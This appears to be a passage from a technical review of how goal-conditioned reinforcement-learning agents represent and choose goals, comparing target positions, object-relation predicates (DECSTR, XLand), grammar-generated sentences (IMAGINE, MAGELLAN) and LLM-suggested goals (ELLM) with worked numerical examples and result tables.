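One result challenges the rule of intermediate difficulty. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a contrastive agent the same hard goal in every attempt. In one task, a robot arm had to put a lid on a box. Random actions never achieved this in 600,000 attempts, but the agent first succeeded after about 3,200, having learned to reach for the lid and push it around. Until that first success, Goal GAN's rule would have excluded the goal as too hard. The agent also did better than one that practised a mix of easy, medium and hard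 goals designed by people.

Liu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why this works. It probably works partly because the policy still trained on many goals taken from its own experience, even though it attempted only one. When they trained the policy on the hard goal alone, performance fell. Relabelling may therefore supply the easier practice that Goal GAN gets by choosing goals. Their experiments show that an agent can learn to reach a difficult position without choosing any goals. They didn't test Goal GAN, so the results don't show that its rule for choosing goals is useless.

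### The five test goals as positions

Of the five test goals, a target position best suits a single one of Gareth Wild's shopping trips, since his car is either in space F20 or it isn't. It doesn't suit his whole project, which needs a record of earlier trips. Doing well in school has no coordinates. For the throw from the rug, a target position can specify that the block ends up on the desk, but not that the player stayed on the rug while it was in the air. Coordinates for seven blocks can describe one finished tower but not "as tall as possible", and with a reward of 0 or 1, adding an eighth block wouldn't increase the reward. In the bin game, coordinates can put one particular ball in the bin, but they can't express "any ball" or count the throws that went in. Florensa and colleagues' general definition allows a goal to be any set of states, which would cover "some ball is in the bin",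 but the regions they used don't. To represent that goal, an agent would need goals that refer to relations between objects, such as one thing being inside another.

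## Goals as relations between objects: DECSTR and XLand

To put a red block beside a green one, an agent whose goals are positions must choose an exact spot for each. It fails if the blocks end up side by side but ten centimetres to the left of those spots. A goal can instead be a *predicate*, which is a statement about objects that is true or false in a given state, such as "red is close to green". The agent can then use whichever arrangement is easiest to reach, but it can no longer aim for a particular spot.

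*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECSTR, an agent whose goals are relations between objects. It controls a simulated robot arm with three coloured blocks in front of it. Its goals use only two predicates, "close" and "above", which the researchers chose because infants show an understanding of both early in life.

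### Thirty-five goals from two predicates

"Red is close to green" means the same as "green is close to red", so three blocks give three values for "close". Order matters for "above", so it has six values. A goal is a list of all nine values, and DECSTR rewards itself when the blocks on the table match the list.

Nine true-or-false values have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but the blocks can physically form only 35 of them. For example, red can't be above green while green is above red, and excluding such contradictions alone leaves 216. The 35 include separate blocks, stacks of two or three, and pyramids. Nobody had to list them in advance, and Akakzia and colleagues argue that choosing predicates takes less knowledge of a domain than writing out every goal with its own reward.

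However, every DECSTR goal fixes all nine values, so the agent can't aim for "red above green" without also specifying how the blue block relates to the other two. The researchers suggest that future work could use goals that specify only some of the relations.

### How DECSTR finds and chooses goals

DECSTR starts with no known goals. When an attempt ends in a new configuration, DECSTR adds it to a list, and it chooses goals only from that list. It therefore can't aim to build a pyramid until an earlier attempt has ended in one.

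After DECSTR has explored alone for an initial period, it also gets help from a simulated partner, which starts 21% of attempts with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and puts a block in the gripper in half of all attempts. Agents trained without the partner did significantly worse, so DECSTR's progress through the 35 configurations depended partly on this help.

To decide what to practise, DECSTR sorts the known configurations into five equal groups by when it discovered them, since easy configurations tend to turn up first. It regularly tests itself. For each group i, C_i is the success rate over the latest 900 tests, and LP_i is the learning progress since the 900 tests before those. It picks group i with probability

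P_i = (1 − C_i)|LP_i| / Σ_j (1 − C_j)|LP_j|

Suppose for simplicity that there are three groups. The success rate has risen from 0.93 to 0.95 in the first, from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second, and from 0 to 0.02 in the third. The numerators are 0.001, 0.15 and about 0.02, so DECSTR picks the second group about 88% of the time. It picks the third more often than the first, even though both have improved by the same amount, because the factor (1 − C_i) is larger when the agent has more left to learn.

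Grouping makes learning progress much easier to measure. With 900 tests in each half, the standard error on a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is only about 0.02. But a group of seven configurations can show clear progress even if the agent never achieves a particular one of them.

### What relations gained over coordinates

DECSTR mastered all 35 configurations, reaching an average success rate of 95% after about 1.24 million attempts. A comparison agent whose goals were target coordinates for each block needed only 708,000. Akakzia and colleagues attribute its speed to relabelling, which gives more frequent feedback when goals are coordinates. That agent also earned a reward for each block it placed correctly, so the type of goal wasn't the only difference.

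Once trained, DECSTR was the more efficient of the two. On average, it moved the blocks 26 centimetres less in total and finished 13 steps sooner, because it could settle for a nearby arrangement.

The largest difference appeared when the agent had to follow people's instructions. A simulated tutor described changes in the agent's recorded attempts, using 102 simple sentences such as "get red above green". A second network learned to turn each sentence into configurations that would satisfy it. DECSTR then carried out 89% of instructions on the first try and 99% within five tries. If it failed, it could switch to another configuration that fitted the same sentence. For example, red can be close to green in a pyramid or flat on the table.

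The network found at least 90% of the configurations that fitted a sentence. When the researchers trained it to produce coordinates instead, it found 6% at most, and none for sentences that were new to it. Sigaud and colleagues attribute the advantage of predicates to their similarity to ordinary instructions. One limitation they note is that DECSTR doesn't use language while it learns its skills, so a tutor can't use language to guide its practice.

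### Five blocks and unfamiliar goals

The number of configurations grows quickly with more blocks. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (Akakzia and Sigaud, 2022) compared the two types of goal using five blocks. With five blocks, the same two predicates give 30 values and over a billion combinations, of which about 75,000 are physically reachable.

Their agents used *graph neural networks*, which treat each block as a node and each pair of blocks as a link. One small network handles every link, so what the agent learns about the red and green blocks also applies to the blue and yellow ones. An ordinary network given all the information as one long list learned nothing useful with either type of goal.

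The predicate agents needed less help than the coordinate agents. They picked goals at random from configurations they had already encountered, and none of their attempts began with blocks already stacked. The coordinate agents needed built-in knowledge of stacks, stack heights chosen by learning progress, and a ready-made stack at the start of a fifth of their attempts. Both types levelled off at an average success rate of about 75%, but they were tested on different sets of goals, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

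The predicate agents failed at stacks of four and five, while the best coordinate agents had some success even with five. The predicate agents rewarded themselves for each block whose relations were all correct. Akakzia and Sigaud blame this reward for the failures because it encouraged the agents to assemble the top of a stack first and then lift it onto the base. The arm can lift two stacked blocks but not three.

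The researchers also kept some goals out of training and tested the agents on them afterwards. They did this only with predicate goals, so the experiment can't show whether predicates transfer to new goals better than coordinates do. It does show how much the network matters:

| Goals kept out of training | Full graph network | Interaction network | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of familiar structures | 93% | 89% | 89% |
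| Pyramids, alone or beside a stack | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stacks of three | 28% | 47% | 64% |

The relation network processes only pairs of blocks, while the other two also combine information about all the blocks. The relation network did best on stacks of three, which need only two pairwise relations, the top block above the middle one and the middle one above the bottom one. It did worst on pyramids, where two blocks have to be close together before a third can rest on both. So an agent may be able to state a new goal in familiar predicates and still fail to reach it.

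### XLand: goals built with "and" and "or"

DeepMind's XLand applies the same approach on a far larger scale. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured floors, movable objects and up to three players. Goals use four relations:

- *near*: two things are within a metre of each other
- *on*: a player or object is touching a floor of a given colour
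- *see*: one thing is in view of another
- *hold*: a player is holding an object

Applied to nine coloured shapes, five floors, the agent and its opponent, these relations give 212 predicates.

A goal joins predicates with "and" to make an *option*, and joins options with "or". Any predicate can also take a "not". If φ_ij is the value of predicate j in option i, the reward for a state s is

r(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s)

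The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only if all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option succeeds. In one test, the goal was to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple cube but not near each other. With all three cubes in a heap, the predicates are 1, 1 and 0, so the reward is 0. The solution is to put the cubes in a line, anywhere in the room, with the purple one in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes around for most of a minute before it found such an arrangement.

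Even a single predicate can define a recognisable game. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is *see(me, opponent)* and the hider's is *not(see(opponent, me))*. Each agent earns a reward at every step its goal holds, so a good hider stays out of sight for as much of the two minutes as possible.

The number of goals grows very fast as predicates are combined. Choosing three predicates out of 200 gives about 1.3 million options, and a goal can have three options. Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁸ goals, and that pairing them gives more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

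### Who sets the goals in XLand

The training system, not the agent, sets these goals. It generates a task, decides whether the agent should practise it, and passes the goal to the agent's network as an input. XLand's agents are therefore not autotelic unless the training system counts as part of the agent.

The system accepts a task only if it passes three tests, each based on ten trial runs:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so the task isn't too easy.
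2. The agent usually beats a player that acts at random, so the task isn't too hard.
3. The random player does badly.

The first two tests, like Goal GAN's rule, select goals of intermediate difficulty. The third removes goals that take no skill, such as not holding a cube. The thresholds changed during training because the researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. When they removed the task filter, scores on the tasks that agents found harder fell by about 65%.

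Early in training, agents also practised undoing goals they had reached. For example, after an agent had put a sphere near a cube, it earned its next reward by separating them. This encouraged it to keep changing things instead of standing still once it had succeeded.

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks whose games had never appeared in training, not even with the colours swapped. It earned some reward in every task except the roughly 5% that people couldn't solve either. This breadth is impressive, but the test set a low bar for skill, since the agent could earn reward by satisfying its goal at just one step out of 900. The 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand measure skill better. In these, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 steps out of 900, but it failed some tasks completely. For example, it couldn't build several ramps in a row, or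 lead another player who was following it onto a particular floor. It learned to lead the other player after about 30 minutes of extra training.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added rules that make objects vanish or appear when certain predicates hold. It also trained an agent that works out unfamiliar rules within minutes, about as fast as people do. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) moved the idea to a simpler grid world, which researchers still use. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the agent isn't told its goal and has to infer it. Goals in all these versions are still conditions on the current state.

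### Many goals, few kinds of goal

A space of 10¹⁸ goals can still be impoverished, because the number of goals is a poor measure of what a representation can express. DECSTR has only 35 goals, but it can aim for "close", which an agent restricted to target positions can't do, even though a single block on a table has infinitely many possible positions.

A fairer comparison would count kinds of goal, by blanking out the particular objects as Davidson and colleagues did with the bedroom games. XLand's 212 predicates then shrink to four relations, or eight conditions if "not" is included. These eight can be combined into 164 options of up to three conditions each, which is still more than the 126 structures in the bedroom games. But XLand's conditions are more limited in what they can describe. Each of the 126 structures includes how long its condition must hold, whereas all 164 of XLand's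 options describe a single moment. XLand also can't specify that an object is moving, broken or inside another object.

Davidson and colleagues' own programs use many predicates, so predicates themselves aren't the problem. Stooke and colleagues also note that they could add more relations to XLand. For example, extending *on* to cover objects as well as floors would allow goals about stacking. But a person has to think of each new relation and write the test for it. DECSTR chooses among configurations it has discovered, but it can't add a new relation such as "inside" by itself. Some human goals also need a different way of scoring, which adding relations wouldn't provide.

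The five test goals show where relations help and where they don't. In the bin game, "or" can express "any ball" by listing the balls, if someone adds a predicate for being inside the bin. But under XLand's scoring, one ball left in the bin would earn a reward at every step, and there is no way to count throws. DECSTR can aim for a particular stack of three blocks, but neither system can aim for the tallest tower possible. For the throw from the rug, XLand could require the player to be on the rug while the block is on the desk, if both surfaces were coloured floors. A player who carried the block to the desk and walked back would also satisfy that goal, because it doesn't specify how the block gets there. For Gareth Wild's project, "the car is in space F20" could be a predicate, but joining the predicates for all 211 spaces with "and" gives a goal that one car can never satisfy, and joining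 them with "or" gives a goal that he would have achieved on his first trip. Finally, a designer could add a predicate called "doing well in school", but would still have the hard task of deciding when it is true.

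## Goals as sentences from a grammar: IMAGINE and MAGELLAN

DECSTR can carry out an instruction such as "get red above green", but it first converts the sentence into a list of true-or-false values, which becomes its goal. Other agents use the sentence itself as the goal. Teodorescu and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, a sentence can leave out irrelevant details. "Go to the garden" doesn't specify the sky's colour, so the agent can succeed in any weather. Second, the agent can recombine words to form new goals. If it can pick up an apple and knows the word "carrot", it can set itself the goal of picking up a carrot, and most of what it learned about picking up apples will still apply.

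Predicates share both advantages to some extent, but people already use sentences to describe what they see. Someone watching a robot can say that it has picked up a red cup without knowing how the robot represents cups or colours. They also don't need to know in advance what the robot can do, as they would to write it a list of tasks.

But language also makes it easy to state goals that nobody could achieve. IMAGINE invents sentences without checking whether the goals are achievable, while MAGELLAN gets its sentences from its designers and learns which ones are worth practising.

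### Learning from a partner's descriptions

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, tested IMAGINE in a flat simulated world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, food and water. Every object is red, green or blue. The agent is a hand that can move, grasp and release. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

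The goals come from a small grammar with three verbs. "Go" takes a place, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" and "grow" take an object or a category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grow any animal". The grammar describes 256 achievable goals. The researchers used 192 for training and held out 64 for testing.

A simulated partner, which is a hand-written program standing in for a parent, takes part in every attempt:

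1. The agent picks a sentence as its goal, and the partner puts the necessary objects in the scene. For "grow red cat", it adds a red cat, some food or water, and one random object.
2. The agent attempts the goal.
3. The partner lists every training sentence that is true of the result. The agent adds any new ones to its stock of goals.
4. The agent stores the final state as a success for the sentences on that list and as a failure for all the other sentences it knows.

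The agent learns its own goal-achievement function from these records. A neural network takes each object i together with the hand and outputs a score r_i, between 0 and 1, for how well they fit the sentence. The goal counts as achieved if any r_i is above 0.5. For "grasp red cat", scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 would mean that the hand is holding the second object, and that it is a red cat. The same network handles every object, so what it learns about red from cats also applies to trees.

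The learned function also makes relabelling possible. IMAGINE tries up to 40 candidate sentences on a stored step and, if the function accepts any, replaces the step's goal with one of them. After training, it achieved 95% of the training goals in new scenes.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

IMAGINE invents goals using a method based on studies of language learning, which found that young children substitute words in patterns they already know. The agent treats two words as interchangeable if it knows two sentences that differ only in those words.

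Suppose the agent knows "grasp red lion", "grow red lion", "grasp green tree" and "grasp red lamp". The first two sentences differ by one word, so the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. Swapping them in the third sentence gives "grow green tree". The partner has never described a growing plant, because the researchers kept those sentences for the test, but the agent can achieve this goal by carrying water to the tree. The same swap in the fourth sentence gives "grow red lamp", which is grammatical but impossible to achieve.

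The swapping rule can't distinguish between these because it works only on words. It produces 136 new sentences from the 192 training sentences. Of the new sentences, 56 (41%) are achievable, although Colas and colleagues give the figure as 45%. All 56 are among the test goals. Another 56 are about growing furniture, food or water, and the remaining 24 are garbled, such as "go left right" and "grasp red blue thing".

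IMAGINE doesn't filter out the impossible sentences. It draws half its goals from known sentences and half from sentences it has generated. If it draws evenly within each half, about 29% of its attempts are at sentences that can never come true.

### What imagination added

The 64 test goals measure five kinds of generalisation. The words "new" and "never" refer to what the partner described in training. The last column gives the results for an agent that didn't invent goals.

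| What was new in the sentence | Example | Test goals | Success without imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour paired with an object | Grasp red tree | 4 | High |
| A word the partner never used | Grasp any flower | 8 | Poor |
| A verb paired with a category | Grasp any animal | 4 | High |
| A verb paired with an object | Grasp any fly | 4 | High |
| A verb that works differently for the new objects | Grow any plant | 44 | Middling |

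The agent achieved 76% of the test goals on average with imagination and 51% without it. Since 44 of the 64 goals are about growing plants, most of this gain probably comes from a single discovery, that plants need water. Before it began inventing goals, the agent brought food to plants as often as water, as it would for animals. Once it started practising goals like "grow green tree", its goal-achievement function rewarded it only when the plant grew, and it gradually switched to water.

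In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer gave a good explanation of why this works. It is easier to learn to recognise success at a new goal than to learn how to achieve it. For example, the agent can recognise that a tree or a lion has grown because it is larger than before, but it has to grow them differently. Inventing goals lets the agent practise tasks where it can already recognise success but can't yet achieve it.

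In a separate test, though, the goal-achievement function that makes this judgement had an F1 score of 0.98 on training sentences and only 0.64 on test sentences. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and missed successes, with 1 as the maximum. The policy also has to handle objects one at a time for imagination to help. When Colas and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network that took in the whole scene at once, test success was 15% with imagination and 17% without.

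The researchers also varied the goals the agent invented. An agent that invented only achievable goals did no better than one that swapped words freely, so the impossible sentences did little harm. But when they doubled the number of useless goals by adding a random string of words for every impossible sentence, the benefit of inventing goals was no longer statistically significant. Entirely random sentences brought no benefit.

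Impossible goals even led to some arguably useful exploration. Agents that invented them brought food and water to furniture more often, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. The agent that invented only achievable goals showed no such increase.

A real parent couldn't describe every attempt, so the researchers also tried a partner who was present only 10% of the time. With this partner, an agent with imagination did about as well on the test goals as an agent without imagination whose partner was always present. It did even better when the partner was present for the first 10% of attempts and then left.

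### A partner who describes too much

IMAGINE's partner mentions only what a few hundred sentences can express. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when far more sentences are true. It used ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation in which an agent can, for example, boil or freeze water in a kitchen. A goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it if the phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. The partner was interested in 14 such goals, some easy and others requiring several steps.

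The agent scored 71.9 on average when the partner mentioned only those 14 goals, but 0 when the partner mentioned everything that was true. In the second case, it collected about 50,000 goals, many of which described containers inside other containers inside others. An agent that replays its memories by drawing evenly from 50,000 goals will pick one of the 14 less than once in 3,000 draws.

Impossible goals did little harm by comparison. The researchers gave an agent 100 goals that named made-up substances, along with the 14 real ones. It scored 67.7, which wasn't significantly different from 71.9. An agent looking for a substance that doesn't exist still moves about and changes things, and the partner can describe the results. This doesn't contradict IMAGINE's poor results with random sentences, because the two experiments measured different things. IMAGINE's agents faced sentences that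 the partner had never used, while the ScienceWorld agents faced the same 14 goals that the partner had been describing.

The best agent in ScienceWorld scored 87.3. It favoured goals it achieved about half the time, sometimes pursued a second goal after the first, and ended with a few random actions. Choosing among sentences can therefore help a great deal, but this agent had few goals to choose from and could track its success rate on each.

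### MAGELLAN: predicting success instead of counting it

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) addressed how an agent can choose among goals when there are too many to keep a record of each. They built Little-Zoo, a text-only relative of Playground with 25 objects: six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores, and water. A goal combines one of two verbs with a target and a scene of four objects, so there are 2 × 25 × 25⁴, or about 19.5 million, goals.

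About 92% of the goals are impossible. "Grow desk" never works, and "grasp rabbit" fails if the scene has no rabbit. "Grow coyote" is harder to judge. The agent has to water a plant, feed the plant to a herbivore, and feed the herbivore to the coyote, which takes at least ten actions. If the scene contains water, a baby elephant, a baby cow and a baby coyote, the goal is impossible because there is no plant.

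The experiments used a sample of 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, 16% were about grasping, and about one in a thousand was about growing a carnivore. Training lasted 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal, which is too few to measure learning progress for each goal separately. Testing every goal at intervals would be more accurate, but even one test per goal after every 1,000 attempts would take 25 times as many attempts as the training.

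MAGELLAN predicts the success rate instead. The agent is a small LLM that reads the goal and the scene as text and chooses an action. A second version of the same LLM reads the same text and estimates C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve goal g. This second version learns from the agent's 5,000 most recent attempts. The loss is −log C(g) if an attempt succeeds and −log(1 − C(g)) if it fails, so a confident wrong prediction produces the largest loss.

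As the predictor learns, MAGELLAN saves copies of it and keeps the latest 100. It then estimates learning progress by giving the same goal to the newest and oldest copies:

LP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_past(g) |

Suppose the agent has been practising "grow carrot" in scenes with water, and the prediction has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. The agent has never tried "grow tomato", but the LLM represents the two sentences similarly, so training on one also changes the prediction for the other, say from 0.1 to 0.35. For "grow desk", the prediction has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01. The learning progress for the three goals is 0.3, 0.25 and 0.01. MAGELLAN picks goals in proportion to these values, so if these were the only three goals, it would choose the tomato about 45% of the time and the desk about 2%.

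It also picks goals at random, every time at first and 20% of the time later. Otherwise it might never try a kind of goal for which it predicts no progress.

The spread from carrots to tomatoes depends on how the LLM represents sentences, which changes with training. When Gaven and colleagues froze the predictor's LLM and trained only a small network on top of it, the agent never learned to do more than grow plants. In the full version, the LLM learned to group similar goals together. It also separated impossible goals by what was missing, such as water or a plant, without being given the reasons.

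### How MAGELLAN compared with counting

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with several other ways of choosing goals. One picked goals uniformly at random. Another kept a separate record of results for each goal. A third pooled results within five groups defined by experts: grasping, growing plants, growing herbivores, growing carnivores, and impossible goals. The last group gives this method a large advantage, because the experts have already identified which goals are impossible.

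The researchers also considered methods that pause to test the agent. Testing every goal would have taken too much computation, so they tested a sample from each expert group in shorter training runs and used the results as a reference for accuracy. With 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN's predictions were about as accurate as those of the method that pooled results by group, and MAGELLAN needed no extra attempts for testing.

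In the main experiment, with eight runs per method, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach at least 90% success in every category. The method with expert groups reached that level faster. When it explored, it picked a group at random, so it could easily avoid impossible goals, while MAGELLAN picked a goal at random and usually got an impossible one.

The researchers then tried goals that the agents hadn't seen in training. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates over training, where 0 is perfect.

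| New goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

A method that records each goal separately has no information about a new one, so it predicts 0. That prediction got a perfect score for carnivores only because agents trained with the method never learned to grow any. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated how well the agent would do with new carnivores.

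The predictor's ability to generalise also helped when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. With MAGELLAN, an agent that had been making progress with carnivores moved straight on to the new carnivore goals and did about as well as one using the expert groups. An agent that wasn't making progress on anything found something new to learn sooner with the expert groups.

These results come from a small LLM in a simple world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to open-ended learning in real settings. Choosing better goals also doesn't reduce the time they take. *HERAKLES* (2025) points out that an agent's progress stalls if each new goal takes longer to master than the last, and proposes learning high-level and low-level skills together.

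MAGELLAN is less autotelic than IMAGINE in one respect, because it chooses among goals but can't invent them. The two approaches would combine well, and Colas and colleagues had already suggested using learning progress to decide which invented sentences to practice.

### What a learned reward can check

IMAGINE's goal-achievement function receives the current state and the change since the start of the attempt. It can therefore check whether an object grew, but not whether the agent picked up a cat and put it back in the same place, because the final state would match the initial one.

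Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, trained functions to check whether a sentence was true of a whole 30-step attempt. The sentences included "shake bush" and "was grasp red chameleon", which is true if the agent held the chameleon earlier and has since let it go. The training data came from about 57,000 attempts by a scripted bot, with 2,672 different descriptions. On sentences kept out of training, the best functions had an F1 score of 0.96 for sentences involving time, and 0.89 for those involving both time and the positions of objects. These results show that a machine can learn to check such sentences, but Karch and colleagues did not test whether an agent could learn to achieve the goals from those checks.

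English can express all five test goals in a sentence or two, but these functions can check very little of them. In the bin game, the word "any" covers every ball, but a function that compares only the start and the end can't count ten throws of the same ball. IMAGINE's function also scores each object separately, so it can't check whether one block is resting on another. Its yes-or-no output can't rank a tower of eight blocks above a tower of seven. For the throw from the rug, a function that processes the whole attempt could in principle learn to detect the player stepping off, if a partner described enough examples. Gareth Wild's goal can be written as "park once in every space", but a function that processes one attempt at a time can't check a project spread over six years of shopping trips. For "do well in school", the function would learn whatever standard the partner used when describing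 pupils. MAGELLAN wouldn't help with any of this, because it predicts success but relies on the environment to check, one state at a time, whether the agent has succeeded.

### Grammatical, achievable and worth doing

A grammar determines only whether a sentence is well formed, so it allows impossible goals, including most of IMAGINE's invented sentences and most of Little-Zoo's goals. Achievable goals can also be pointless, as the 50,000 goals in ScienceWorld show. In IMAGINE and ScienceWorld, only the partner's choice of what to describe indicates what a person might care about. Learning progress doesn't indicate this, because an agent can improve as steadily at putting boxes inside boxes as at anything useful.

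The designers' vocabulary also limits both sets of goals. IMAGINE can't invent a goal about flowers until somebody mentions flowers, and swapping one word at a time never produces a new sentence pattern or verb. Ignoring objects, colours and places, IMAGINE's 256 achievable goals are of only three kinds, and Little-Zoo's 19.5 million are of two. The NeurIPS reviewers made a similar complaint about IMAGINE's small grammar, which Colas and colleagues had chosen so that they could analyse generalisation carefully. A larger vocabulary wouldn't entirely remove the designer's influence. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that even an agent designed to come up with its own goals is still constrained by its implementation or its prompt.

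Davidson and colleagues include "short natural language descriptions" among the impoverished forms of goal. The goals in IMAGINE and MAGELLAN are narrow because the agents have small vocabularies and can check only simple facts. Shortness isn't the cause, since a phrase as short as "do well in school" can express a broad goal. Later researchers turned to pretrained language models for goals that are both possible and sensible, because these models have far larger vocabularies and were trained on a great deal of text about what people do.

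## Goals suggested by a language model: ELLM and LMA3

ELLM and LMA3, two systems from 2023, use an LLM to suggest goals, so neither depends on a small grammar as IMAGINE did. Davidson and colleagues cite both systems when they call short natural language descriptions impoverished.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM as an alternative to seeking novelty. An agent that seeks novelty in a house could keep rearranging the furniture in new ways without ever doing anything useful. The researchers wanted goals that were varied but also made sense, such as chopping a tree rather than drinking it. They also wanted goals to suit the moment, so that the agent would try to chop a tree only when one was in view.

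### How ELLM rewards a suggestion

ELLM's main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. The original game has a single "do" action, which attacks a zombie or eats a plant depending on what the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, including nonsensical ones such as "drink furnace". At each step, ELLM works as follows:

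1. A hand-written program called a *captioner* describes the scene in words. It lists the kinds of object in view and in the player's inventory, and mentions whether the player is hungry or otherwise unwell.
2. An LLM receives this description, a list of valid verbs and two worked examples, and suggests what to do. If the player can see water and a cow, it might suggest "drink water" and "attack cow".
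3. A novelty filter deletes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what it did, for example "attack cow".
5. The agent earns a reward if this caption is similar enough to one of the remaining suggestions.

To compare a caption c with a suggestion g, a neural network E converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

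sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The reward is the caption's highest similarity to any suggestion if that exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the suggestion is (3, 4) and the caption is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent gets a reward of 0.96. If the caption is (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and the agent gets no reward.

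The novelty filter turned out to be essential. Without it, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else.

ELLM is a borderline case of an autotelic agent because it never commits to one goal and is rewarded for achieving any of the language model's suggestions. In one version, the policy received all the suggestions as a single string. In another, it received none and had to learn from the rewards alone. The two versions explored about equally well.

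### What ELLM learned in Crafter and Housekeep

Du and colleagues measured exploration by counting the Crafter achievements, such as placing a table or making a sword, that an agent unlocked per episode. They compared ELLM with an "oracle" agent that was given every sensible goal, and with several agents rewarded for novelty.

| What earned a reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| Any sensible goal in the game, checked exactly (oracle) | 9 |
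| Goals suggested by the LLM (ELLM) | About 6 |
| Any verb and noun not yet tried in the episode, even "drink tree" | Under 3 |
| States far from others in the agent's memory (APT) | Under 3 |
| States that a prediction network found unfamiliar (RND) | Under 3 |

About 65% of the LLM's suggestions were sensible, possible and suited to the situation. Another 5%, such as building a house, were mostly sensible but impossible in Crafter. The rest either made no sense, such as "mine grass", or didn't fit the situation, such as making a table without wood. Senseless goals made up 16% of suggestions but 32% of rewarded ones, because the system counted an action as done if the agent merely tried it in front of the right object.

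People may have chosen some of the goals themselves by writing the worked examples in the prompt. Six of the seven suggestions in those examples were among the ten good goals that earned the agent rewards. However, ELLM's success didn't depend on those seven examples. When the researchers tried a new prompt with only two example goals, the agent explored about as well, even though the share of good suggestions fell to 34%.

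Missing suggestions harmed the agent's learning more than bad ones did. The LLM never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so the agent was never rewarded for making one. IMAGINE had coped well with sentences describing impossible goals, but an agent that relies entirely on an LLM's suggestions may never learn a skill the LLM leaves out. Du and colleagues proposed combining ELLM with a reward for novelty, or including the agent's past achievements in the prompt.

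They also tested whether this exploration helped with later tasks. Training the same network further worked poorly in Crafter, so they trained a new agent for each task and let the old policy choose half of its exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method tested that had some success on all seven tasks.

In the second test, Housekeep, a simulated robot had to tidy one of four rooms, each with five misplaced objects. The LLM classified each place as right or wrong for each object. It correctly rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places, but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. While exploring, ELLM outperformed the novelty-seeking agents in three of the four rooms, and its success was much higher in the two rooms where the LLM had accepted the largest share of right places. Some of the LLM's mistakes were matters of opinion. For example, it classified the living room table as a right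 place for a vase, but the survey behind Housekeep's answers didn't.

### Only what the captions mention

The LLM could suggest almost anything, but the agent could earn a reward only for what the captioner described. In Crafter, the hand-written captioner named only the agent's action, so there were at most 260 captions. ELLM could not have practised one of the later tasks, planting two plants in a row, in advance because no caption described a row.

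Du and colleagues therefore also trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. These were full sentences about what had happened, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. The reward then missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, rather than the chopping. It also rewarded many achievements that hadn't happened. For example, an agent that chopped a tree usually earned the reward for chopping grass too. ELLM explored less well with this captioner, but still reasonably well.

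Similarity is an even poorer test of goals with several steps. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that similarity can be high when the agent completes only part of a task or does the right things in the wrong order. For instance, "collect wood, then build a table" and "build a table, then collect wood" contain the same words, but a player who starts with no wood can do only the first.

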